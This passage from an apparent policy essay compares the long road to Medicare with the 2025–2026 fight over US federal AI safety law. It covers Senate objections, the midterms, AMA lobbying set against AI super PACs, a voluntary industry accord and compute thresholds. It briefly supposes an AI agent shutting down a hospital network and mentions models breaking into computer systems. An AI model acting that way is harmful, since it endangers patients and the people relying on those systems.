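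Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal law to preempt the "patchwork" of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily or "in a closed manner". Warner's supporters could fairly have replied that Cruz had not published his own bill. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner promised to continue and expected Congress to be away until after the election.

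We can learn almost nothing from these two defeats about how many senators supported the bills. A single senator can block such a request, and sponsors often make one knowing that somebody will object. But the objector has to give reasons in public, which helps later drafters. A drafter in 2027 knows that Paul wants a narrower definition, and that Cruz wants the Commerce Department to have less power and the bill to address state law. Either man might still vote against a bill with those changes.

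### The talks between Cruz and Klobuchar

Few people had seen the bill with the best chance in the Senate, which Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Aides told Roll Call that it built on Thune and Klobuchar's bill on AI innovation and accountability, which had cleared committee in the previous Congress and then lapsed. So the senators were already reusing a failed bill, though it is unclear how much of it survived because the new text has not been published.

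Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The first two had been aims of SB 1047 that Wiener gave up in California. If the report is right, Cruz, an unlikely successor to Wiener, was prepared to discuss fairly strict federal rules in return for preemption. Obernolte and Trahan had made roughly the same bargain in the House.

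Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. She aired her concerns publicly on 9 September (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*) and opposed preempting state laws unless the federal standard was strong. By 29 September the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) quote Cruz as saying any committee vote "would have to be during a lame duck".

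### Which stream was missing

In Kingdon's terms, September 2026 had a problem and proposals, but it lacked the part of the politics stream that depends on who holds office. The public mood was moving towards regulation, and so were some Republicans. But neither the Speaker, who controlled what reached the House floor, nor the president, who could veto any bill that passed, wanted a law.

The policy stream was arguably weak too. In Kingdon's model, proposals must be acceptable as well as written down, and Roll Call found no bill with "a critical mass of support". The drafts differed on who should regulate, whether the government should see models before release, and what should happen to state laws. Even a sympathetic president would have had to choose among them.

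Still, the Congress of 1965 also started with rival proposals, and Mills was able to combine several of them because he had the authority and a president who would sign the result. It seems that a determined chairman can resolve disagreement among drafts, but he could not have solved the other problem in September.

That month's news may also have been too mild. The companies disclosed intrusions into computer systems, whereas about a hundred people had died by the time Congress tightened the drug bill in 1938. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, seems to have had a similar threshold in mind. He told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, and otherwise take up the issue in the lame duck session. By early December that session had not produced an AI safety law.

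### The midterms of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won their largest House majority since 1992, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December the Democrats had at least 259 House seats to 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They had held 215 House seats and 47 Senate seats after the 2024 election, so they gained more seats in each chamber than Johnson's Democrats did in 1964.

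AI was an issue in the 2026 midterms. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. In a CBS exit poll, large majorities opposed a data center in their own community, and the voters who opposed one leaned towards the Democrats. Several winners attacked technology companies in their victory speeches. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mocked executives who build bunkers and warn that their own product could cause human extinction.

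This is weaker support for a frontier AI law than it looks, because the NBC question put AI and data centers together. A voter who is angry about a data center may be thinking of electricity bills, water or noise, which the main safety bills would do little about. A new majority could satisfy many of these voters with a law on where companies may build, without addressing incident reports or audits. Voters in 1964 had a much clearer proposal to consider, the hospital insurance that the Senate had just passed, and polls had shown strong support for the idea.

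It is also unclear who in the next Congress would write the bill. Lieu had privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. A select committee is temporary, covers a single subject, and can usually investigate but not send bills to the floor. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that House Democrats nominated Hakeem Jeffries for Speaker by 251 votes to 11. Jeffries would not rule out a select committee in October, but in November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their committees' authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the proposal.

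The committee leaders have an obvious interest in winning this dispute, but they have a point. A select committee could spend a year on hearings and then hand its conclusions to the same committees that could have started drafting in January. In 1951 Truman declined to back the plan for the elderly because he was waiting for his own health commission. But the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and neither has the undivided control over AI that Ways and Means had over a wage tax. A select committee would at least give one group of members a reason to settle the disagreements.

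Democrats have been more specific about investigations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the ones members have promised, under headings that include AI companies, data centers and chips. It covers only investigations, so it can't show how much members care about bills by comparison. Hearings can help a bill, and Kefauver spent more than a year on them before he introduced his drug bill. But the promised investigation of Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, might get in the way of AI legislation. Jeffries has accused him of "corrupt abuse of power" over the chip company Nvidia. The FRONTIER Act and Warner's bill would both put the new AI regulator in Lutnick's department, and Democrats may not want to give him more authority while they are investigating him.

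### January 1965 and January 2027

The table compares the Congress that passed Medicare with the one that meets on 3 January 2027.

| | January 1965 | January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House | 295 Democrats, up from 258 | At least 259 Democrats, up from 215 |
| Senate | 68 Democrats, up from 66 | 56 Democrats, up from 47 |
| President | Johnson, who wanted the bill | Trump, who opposes binding rules; his term ends in January 2029 |
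| Filibuster | Two-thirds of senators voting could end debate; Medicare passed 68–21 | 60 votes needed, so at least 4 Republicans |
| Veto | No threat | Two-thirds of each chamber needed to override: about 31 House Republicans and 11 in the Senate |
| Party agreement | Most Democrats behind one hospital plan, with southern dissenters; Republicans split | No agreed bill; both parties divided |

The Democrats' majority in the new House is almost exactly the same size as the one that failed to pass Medicare in 1963 and 1964. The comparison slightly understates the new majority's strength, because many Democrats in 1963 were southern conservatives who voted with the Republicans on health insurance. The parties are more disciplined now, but not on AI regulation. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally wanted heavier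 regulation than Republicans, but that lawmakers were "all over the map" even within their own parties.

The filibuster is a smaller obstacle than a veto. Hawley and Kennedy have both sponsored AI safety bills, so finding four Republican senators to support a modest one seems possible. A simple majority could also abolish the filibuster. It could not overcome a veto, and asking 31 House Republicans to override one for a bill their president has called unnecessary is a lot to ask.

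January 1959 is probably a closer match for January 2027. Democrats won 283 House seats in the 1958 midterms under President Eisenhower, who opposed health insurance through Social Security. Two years later, Ways and Means rejected the Forand bill, and Congress passed Kerr-Mills, a milder law that Eisenhower was willing to sign. The match is imperfect, because Democrats on the committee helped kill the Forand bill before Eisenhower could veto it. But it suggests that a big congressional victory under an unwilling president tends to produce either a modest law or a useful defeat. Medicare came almost seven years after the 1958 election.

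Trump may be less firmly opposed than his posts suggest. Two weeks after the "hoax" post, he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, which allowed that it might "make sense" to turn its commitments into law over time. His administration also wants Congress to override state AI laws, and Democrats could demand binding federal rules in exchange. But they would give up more by accepting preemption now than they would have before November. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. The politics in those states look more like 1965 than the politics in Congress do, because a governor and a legislature of the same party could pass an AI law in 2027 without federal approval.

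Congress could also attach AI provisions to a bill the president needs. This has worked once against Trump. He vetoed the defence authorisation that carried the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, though for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. But that Act mostly organised and funded research. If a rule on frontier models were the reason for the veto, congressional leaders might well drop the rule to save the rest of the bill.

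### Elections, accidents and the drafts they need

The window for Medicare opened after an election, while the one in September 2026 opened after a run of incidents, as the windows for drug laws in 1937 and 1962 had opened after poisonings and birth defects. This difference matters to anyone deciding what to draft.

Election dates are known in advance, so supporters of a federal AI law can already plan for January 2029, when there will be a new president, and use the two years before it to settle their disagreements. Unlike an accident, an election also replaces the people who said no. But it doesn't make the subject urgent, and the winners arrive with many other promises to keep. A bill drafted for an election therefore needs a high place on the winning party's list and a committee chairman who will take it up in the first weeks. It can be long, because the committee has time to work on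 it, as in January 1965, when nobody feared that the public would lose interest in hospital bills by April.

An accident comes without notice, so it has to change the minds of members of Congress who may have opposed regulation the week before. Sometimes it changes nearly all of them. Both chambers passed the drug law of 1962 unanimously, and the Senate passed the Patriot Act 98–1. Majorities that large can override a veto, so an accident could produce an AI safety law before 2029 even if Trump continued to oppose one. The Democrats' victory in November probably can't do so by itself. Solender writes that crises are now the most common occasion for the parties to cooperate. Two of his examples, the infrastructure and semiconductor laws of 2021 and 2022, took so long that it's hard to call them responses to a crisis. The gun safety law of 2022 fits much better, since Congress passed it a month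 after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas.

A bill meant to be passed after an accident has to be ready at all times, though its author can't predict what the accident will be. A bill written around stolen model weights won't help much if the disaster is an agent that shuts down a hospital network. The safest approach is probably to write the bill in separable parts, so that leaders can take the two or three that fit. Senator Copeland did something like this in 1937, when he put the control of new drugs into a short, separate bill. The draft also needs to answer the obvious objections before the accident, because nobody will wait for answers afterwards. The Patriot Act's section on business records shows the risk of leaving them until later.

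Few of the current bills suit both an election and a serious accident. The FRONTIER Act is better suited to an election, since it depends on licensing rules, a new office and deadlines that run for a year or more. Its section on emergency orders could stand alone, though, and Congress might want that part first after an accident. Kennedy's kill switch bill is simple enough to pass in a week. But Paul's question about prescription software would come up again, and somebody should write the answer into the bill before then.

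## Organised opposition: the AMA and the AI industry

The American Medical Association (AMA) helped to defeat Truman's plan and held off the smaller plans that followed for more than a decade. It then failed to stop Medicare, but the law's terms suited its members. The AI industry has more money than the AMA had and easier access to the president, but its companies disagree about regulation and much of the public has turned against them.

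### Whitaker and Baxter

Truman's surprise victory in 1948 frightened the AMA. Its president-elect warned of "Armageddon", and its trustees levied a special assessment on members to raise $3.5 million, which they spent on Campaigns, Inc., a California firm run by a married couple, Clem Whitaker and Leone Baxter. Alsan and Neberai (2024), in *Why Doesn’t the United States Have National Health Insurance?*, call it the country's first political public relations firm. The firm had won 58 of its 63 contests over state legislation. In one of them, it worked for California's doctors against Governor Earl Warren's state health insurance plan, which lost in the Assembly by 39 votes to 38.

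Whitaker told Oscar Ewing, the official in charge of Social Security, that after the fight with Warren the national plan would be "a cinch to beat". The first step would be to give it a bad name, "socialized medicine". Truman had been denying that charge since 1945, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Truman's health plan was stymied by opponents* quotes Senator Taft calling the plan "the most socialistic measure this Congress has ever had before it". Whitaker's firm provided a way to repeat the charge to most of the country.

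Doctors carried out much of the campaign. The firm sent them about 50 million printed items, including pamphlets, posters and cartoons, and asked them to warn their patients about the plan. Doctors also took prewritten resolutions to local clubs, which passed them and sent them to Congress. According to PBS, more than 1,800 national organisations endorsed the campaign, including the American Bar Association and the American Legion. Baxter believed that lobbying a senator directly brought only temporary success. She said the senator would "hear from home" if the voters were convinced.

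Before the 1950 midterms, the AMA ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that showed a bald eagle and called national health insurance an "un-American excursion into state socialism". It had written to some 23,000 corporations and 7,000 retailers asking them to advertise at the same time. The New Republic reported that the 24 largest insurance companies promised "heavy advertising artillery", and that Whitaker and Baxter said the railroads and private power companies were cooperating. About 60 percent of the newspapers that carried the AMA's advertisement also carried supporting ones, usually about three per issue.

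Truman's side had no effective response to the AMA. The administration planned a publicity campaign but dropped it, partly because officials worried about the limits on lobbying by the executive branch. The Committee for the Nation's Health, which campaigned for the plan, had far less money than the AMA, and a 1947 law restricted what unions could spend on politics.

Consumer prices have risen roughly fourteenfold since 1949, which gives the following approximate sums:

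| Spending | Money of the day | Money of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMA special assessment, 1948 | $3.5 million | $50 million |
| AMA campaign, eight months of 1949 | $1.4 million | $20 million |
| AMA campaign, total | $4–4.5 million | $55–65 million |
| Whitaker and Baxter's fee, per year | $100,000 | $1.4 million |
| Allies' advertisements, 1950 | $19 million | $260 million |
| AI super PACs on both sides, 2025–26 | $79 million | $79 million |

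The figures for the AMA's own spending are fairly consistent. The New Republic's *Give ’em health, Harry* gives a membership of 142,000 and a levy of $25 each, which comes to $3.55 million. Time reported the eight-month figure in 1949, when the AMA voted to charge regular dues for the first time in its 102-year history. The $1.5 million that InsuranceNewsNet gives for 1945 is probably this later spending, misdated. The figure for the allies' spending is less reliable, because Alsan and Neberai take it from a single 1950 article and it is more than four times what the AMA itself spent.

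### What the campaign changed

Alsan and Neberai measured the campaign's effect by comparing places with high and low exposure to its pamphlets and advertisements, before and after it began. They gave pamphlets more weight where more doctors belonged to the AMA, and advertisements more weight where more people read newspapers. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation lowered support for Truman's plan by about six percentage points and accounted for about a fifth of the growth in private health insurance between 1949 and 1954. Republican members of Congress from heavily exposed areas were more likely to oppose the plan and to use the campaign's phrases.

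The firm didn't choose its targets at random, so these estimates are reliable only if the two groups of places would otherwise have changed in the same way. The two economists checked whether the groups' earlier trends differed and found no difference that worried them. They also found no convincing effect on the Republican share of the vote, which counts slightly against the claim that the AMA punished Truman's supporters at the polls in 1950.

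It is unclear whether the AMA's campaign defeated Truman's health bill. Senator Murray had shelved the 1946 version more than two years before the AMA hired the firm, and the House Ways and Means Committee had never been willing to hear it. The 1949 bill would probably have failed without the campaign too. The campaign had a more lasting effect on the health coverage people had in place of a national plan.

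Whitaker wanted "to put a permanent stop to the agitation" for compulsory insurance, and he thought the most important step was to enrol Americans in private plans. Doctors therefore told patients that the government plan was dangerous and that a voluntary one was available. In 1948 Ewing estimated that less than 3 percent of the population had anything close to comprehensive insurance. Enrolment in private plans covering doctors' care then grew from about 10 million people when the campaign began to about 30 million in 1954. Union bargaining and tax rules also encouraged this growth, and each new subscriber had less reason to want Truman's plan.

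The private plans usually left out old people, infants and pregnant women. The National Library of Medicine's *The Battle over National Health Insurance* links these limits to the later demand for Medicare, because private insurance came through jobs and didn't reach the retired or the poor. The AMA's alternative had therefore made a universal plan much harder to pass and left the old as the obvious group for a smaller plan.

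### How the doctors lost, and what they were paid

Time reported that the AMA's retiring president told its convention, "we have defeated the efforts to socialize medicine." When the Forand and King-Anderson bills appeared, the AMA attacked them as socialized medicine too. In 1961 it founded a political action committee and distributed a recording of the actor Ronald Reagan warning that government insurance for the old would lead to socialism. But this time it had no good alternative, because private insurers avoided the old and the Kerr-Mills Act was working badly.

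After the 1964 election the AMA no longer had the votes in Ways and Means, and its advertisements for Eldercare only helped to widen the bill. By refusing every compromise, it had given up most of its say over whether a law passed. It still had much influence over the terms, because some doctors were talking about a boycott, and Medicare would be useless to patients if doctors refused to treat them.

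The law gave doctors most of what they could have asked for:

- Its first section barred federal officials from "any supervision or control over the practice of medicine".
- Medicare paid "reasonable" charges, which depended on what doctors already charged, so there was no government price list.
- A doctor could bill the patient directly and charge more than Medicare considered reasonable. The patient then claimed what Medicare would pay and covered the rest.
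- Private insurers handled the claims. Many of them were Blue Shield plans, which local medical societies had started in response to hospital insurance and proposals for public schemes.
- Radiologists, anaesthetists and pathologists who worked in hospitals could bill as independent doctors. The Senate had voted to pay them through the hospital plan, but the final text followed the House.

Johnson met the AMA's leaders at the White House in the week he signed the law, and the boycott remained minor. Medicare also paid for many patients whom doctors had previously treated free or at a discount. The concession on "reasonable" charges had secured the doctors' cooperation, but their fees rose faster than other prices in the next few years. Congress took more than twenty years to replace those charges with a national fee schedule, which it passed in 1989 and which took effect in 1992.

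### Lobbying the states, and trying to stop them

AI companies had no network of members comparable to the AMA's when California took up SB 1047 in 2024, so they lobbied more directly. OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener that the bill would drive away talent and that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also objected. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi criticised it publicly. Newsom vetoed it, and because opponents had only him to persuade, they didn't need a national campaign.

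But the industry was already split. Anthropic asked for amendments, and Wiener accepted several, including the removal of a new state agency. The company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill, and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright, a kind of support that Truman's plan never had from a major medical organisation.

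In New York, industry groups pressed Governor Hochul to veto or rewrite the RAISE Act. She obtained lighter duties and lower penalties, which were largely what the companies wanted. In either state, the effect of lobbying is hard to separate from the governor's own judgment. But both governors intervened after the legislature had passed the stronger bill by a large majority. At that stage, a few well-connected companies have their greatest advantage over a large but scattered public.

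Fighting bills one state at a time is slow, and in 2025 the industry's allies tried to stop all the states at once. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. Senator Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money to fit the rules of budget reconciliation. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and the use of artists' voices, but withdrew her support the next day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

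That margin overstates how many senators opposed the moratorium. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, its supporters could see it would lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Still, a Republican Senate rejected a measure that much of the industry and the White House wanted, mainly because it would have blocked state regulation and put almost nothing in its place. An attempt to attach preemption to that year's defence bill also failed.

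President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. He threatened states that had such laws with the loss of some broadband funds, and asked his advisers for a bill that would preempt state laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the threat depends on what judges and Congress do. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

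### The super PACs of 2026

Investors and executives launched Leading the Future, the first large network of AI super PACs, in August 2025, seven weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Each gift is about half of what the AMA set out to raise from its entire membership in 1948, adjusted to 2026 dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

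A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

Sledge found in Federal Election Commission records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores. Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, was running for Congress in Manhattan. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives slightly higher figures, with more than $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

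Leading the Future could therefore claim to have beaten the legislator behind a safety law, although it was outspent and the seat went to someone with similar views. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores telling The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He was explaining his own defeat, so his claim deserves somewhat less weight. A state legislator considering sponsoring a bill may pay more attention to the $8.1 million than to Lasher's opinions.

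After that race the networks became cautious. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and Leading the Future was spending mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Across the cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

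Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Most of the Republicans that either network supported in close races lost, but Republicans were losing nearly everywhere that year, so the results don't show that the AI money caused the defeats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that most of the two industries' combined spending in competitive races backed losers. Crypto accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million they spent, so that finding is mainly about crypto.

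Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that was the model for the AI networks, announced that it had backed the winner in 92 percent of its races. White points out that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that such groups get much of their influence from legislators' fear of them, and that legislators should now be less afraid. Leading the Future still ended the cycle with just over $20 million, enough for about two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

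### The accord as a substitute for a law

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on AI safety with President Trump. The accord calls for four layers of control, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company monitors what its models can do, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses both. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

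The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it refers only vaguely to later laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that it was "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Cruz blocked Senator Warner's safety bill on the same day.

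Like the AMA's private insurance, the accord gave opponents of a law an answer when supporters said that nothing was being done. A senator who doesn't want to vote on mandatory audits can now say that the companies have already agreed to be audited.

But the accord is a much weaker substitute than private insurance was. Private insurance reduced demand for Truman's plan because it paid people's bills, and subscribers would quickly find out if their insurer refused to pay. Nobody outside an AI company can easily tell whether its auditor was thorough, since the findings go to the company's board. The accord may therefore satisfy politicians for a while without doing much to reassure voters. It also covers only the six companies that signed it, and any of them can stop complying without breaking a law.

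Its failures could help the drafters of later bills, as the failures of Kerr-Mills did. On 3 December the White House said that the companies would set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for the internal controls would follow by 31 January. These dates make the promises easier to check. If a company misses one, or an accident happens at a company whose auditor had found no problems, supporters of a statute will have a concrete case. If all six comply, a later Congress could write their practice into law with fewer objections, as California did when it made safety frameworks compulsory. Similarly, the private insurers that the AMA had promoted as an alternative to a government plan ended up processing Medicare's claims.

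A voluntary arrangement also carries a legal risk for the companies. After the September calls for a slowdown, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Lau and colleagues report that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Competitors who agree on limits to their products will always be open to that accusation. Companies are much less open to it when they are obeying the same statute, so even a reluctant company has a reason to want a law.

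### Are AI companies harder to beat than doctors were?

The AMA had 142,000 members, more than 300 for each seat in the House. They saw voters in private, often when the voters badly wanted advice, and most patients had no reason to suspect they were hearing part of a national campaign. Frontier AI companies have only a few offices, mostly in a handful of cities. Their most visible presence elsewhere is the data center, and in November voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. The companies can advertise in any district, but advertising won't give them the kind of trust that made the doctors' pamphlets effective.

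A pessimist can reply that the AI companies don't need public support. The AMA had to win over the public because Truman supported the plan and the Democrats held Congress. An industry with a sympathetic president needs only his veto, and the six signatories are few enough to meet with him together. On this view, public anger matters less than it did in 1949, at least until the president's term ends in January 2029.

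The pessimist's other argument is that AI safety laws, unlike Medicare, offer their opponents no money. Doctors could lose the vote in 1965 and still gain, because Medicare was going to spend billions of dollars on medical care and most of its rules on fees were negotiable. A safety law takes up a company's staff time and may delay its best product, and it benefits the public by preventing accidents. Congress can lighten the rules, but past a certain point that defeats their purpose, whereas paying doctors generously still left old people with insurance. If Medicare passed partly because Mills could offer its opponents generous payment, AI bills lack one of the things that made it possible.

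This is a good argument, but it overlooks what Congress could offer AI companies instead of money. The most valuable concession is preemption, which would replace a growing number of state laws with one set of federal rules. Congress could also protect companies from antitrust suits over safety agreements, or from some lawsuits after an accident. The talks over the FRONTIER Act and the Cruz-Klobuchar bill suggest that the companies' allies value preemption highly. Each new state law lets Congress ask for more in return. But Congress would run the same risk it ran with doctors' fees, of giving away too much and finding the concession very hard to take back. Permanent preemption in exchange for a weak federal regulator would be a worse bargain than Medicare's agreement to pay doctors' "reasonable" charges.

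The companies' disagreements probably help the supporters of a law, though less than one might expect. When Anthropic says it can comply with an audit rule, its competitors have trouble claiming the rule is impossible. A large AI company might also accept an audit requirement because it would bind its competitors, as the drug companies accepted manufacturing standards in 1962. But a company's support also lets opponents describe safety bills as its scheme to burden the others. Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing "regulatory capture", and Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's movement. An endorsement from Anthropic may persuade a Democratic governor but not a Republican senator.

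Public distrust of AI helps supporters of safety bills mainly if it stays focused on frontier safety. Sledge attributes the super PACs' retreat to anger over data centers and lost jobs, and a legislator can respond to both without addressing frontier safety. The AMA's opponents had the reverse problem in 1949, because they had a precise bill but the public was losing interest in it. By 1965 old people and the unions had linked a widespread grievance, the cost of hospital care, to one plan. No organisation has yet done this for AI safety, and Public First spent its largest sum on a candidate who lost.

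## What happens to a draft while it waits

The proposal for health insurance for the elderly survived its long wait because a few federal officials, and later the unions, kept revising it, and because its main mechanism, a tax set as a percentage of wages, remained usable. AI bills also have determined sponsors, but those sponsors have less support, and some of the numbers in their bills are already out of date.

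### The officials who stayed

Wilbur Cohen worked on health insurance, in and out of government, for more than twenty years. In his 1985 essay *Reflections on the enactment of Medicare and Medicaid*, he recalls helping to draft the 1943 Wagner-Murray-Dingell bill and Truman's 1945 message. In 1957 he helped Senator Kennedy draw up a programme for the aged. He chaired Kennedy's task force in 1960 and then spent four years getting Medicare through Congress.

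I. S. Falk, who ran the Social Security Administration's research bureau, stayed with the subject even longer. The agency's history credits him with the 1950 plan to insure only people who drew Social Security benefits. Cohen writes that he suggested the idea to Oscar Ewing himself, as a "fall-back position". Both accounts may be right, since Falk's staff had been working on the plan for months before Ewing heard of it that December. Falk never gave up on the larger plan, and in 1977 his *Proposals for National Health Insurance in the USA* still called national health insurance a "needed development".

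Besides keeping a text on file, these men tried to prepare the government to run health insurance. Cohen describes a strategy he drew up in 1950 to give it practice in dealing with doctors and hospitals before it tried to insure anyone. Congress first let federal money pay the medical bills of people on welfare. It then protected the pension records of disabled workers, a step that required doctors to certify disability, and in 1956 it added cash benefits for them. Arthur Hess, the first director of disability insurance, later became the first director of health insurance under Medicare, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance (2020). Congress did pass the laws in that order, but Cohen was writing 35 years later, and the sequence probably looks neater in his essay than it did at the time.

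The practice helped in early 1965. In a closed committee meeting, Wilbur Mills suddenly asked Cohen whether he could combine the hospital plan with voluntary insurance for doctors' bills, and wanted a draft the next day. Cohen asked for more time, and Mills refused. Robert Ball, the Commissioner of Social Security, had his staff write the specifications virtually overnight, while lawyers from Congress and the health department worked on the legal text. An advocacy group with a good bill already written could not have redrafted it that quickly.

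Civil servants could not run a public campaign, and until 1957 nobody else was running a strong one. That year the AFL-CIO, with 14 million members, made government health insurance its top legislative priority. In 1961 its allies, with help from the White House, organised the National Council of Senior Citizens. Aime Forand, who had by then left Congress, led the council, which within months brought together retirees' clubs and church groups with about a million members.

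### The people who hold the AI drafts

Scott Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's old House seat in November 2026, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). His campaign promised a federal regulator, disclosure rules that build on SB 53, and minimum safety standards. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that he wants audits and a kill switch. California's SB 1047 had versions of both, but Wiener had to give them up to get SB 53 signed.

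Wiener will have much less power in the House than he had in Sacramento. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, points out that he will be a freshman in a majority with its own ideas about AI. He has said he would seek a place on a select committee if the Democrats create one. Such a committee probably couldn't send legislation to the floor, but neither could the Senate's committee on aging, and its 1959 hearings around the country helped draw public attention to old people's medical bills.

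Alex Bores told constituents in a May newsletter (New York State Assembly, 2026) that this session was his last, and in June he lost his race for Congress. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits until the industry's super PAC attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin may be right, but Bores will be out of office from January. Forand's second career shows that a sponsor can still be useful outside a legislature.

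The state sponsors also work together. In September 2026 Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote Illinois's law, called on AI companies to agree on a slower pace of development and let outsiders verify it. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, the announcement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, describes New York's law as building on SB 53 and Illinois's as the first to require outside safety auditors. If one of the three loses an election or stops working on the issue, the other two still know why each clause is there.

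The Center for AI Policy, which wrote the model licensing bill of 2024, ran out of money and closed in 2025, before the bill could be revived. In one of the Center's last projects, an employee estimated what the bill would cost the government and companies, according to its *AI Policy Weekly #77*. A former staff member explains the closure in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*. In two years the Center held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to change draft bills, but it also hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lost two of its founding members.

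The former employee, who was asking for donations, estimates that less than 3 percent of the money for AI safety goes to advocacy. In the campaign for health insurance, the AFL-CIO could pay its lobbyists from members' dues, whereas the Center depended on a few donors who could change their minds within a year. The former employee also complained that no advocacy group was still working on strong model legislation. That was out of date by late 2026, when Congress had several strict proposals to consider. The Center's bill is still available to copy, but the people who could explain or amend it scattered when the Center closed.

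Above all, the AI drafts lack an equivalent of the Social Security Administration, a permanent agency whose staff want the law and know how to administer it. New York's new AI office could become one for the state. The nearest federal candidates are offices that Congress has not yet created.

### How the thresholds have aged

Medicare's payroll contribution stayed current because it was set as a percentage, so the amount collected rose with wages. Only the ceiling on taxable earnings went out of date, and it was easy to replace because everyone could see how much wages had risen.

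SB 1047's two limits, 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power, are harder to check. Few developers publish these figures, but outsiders can estimate them. For most language models,

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model that it uses for each word, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, puts the training text of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. With that much text, a model needs about 1.1 trillion active parameters to reach 10^26 operations.

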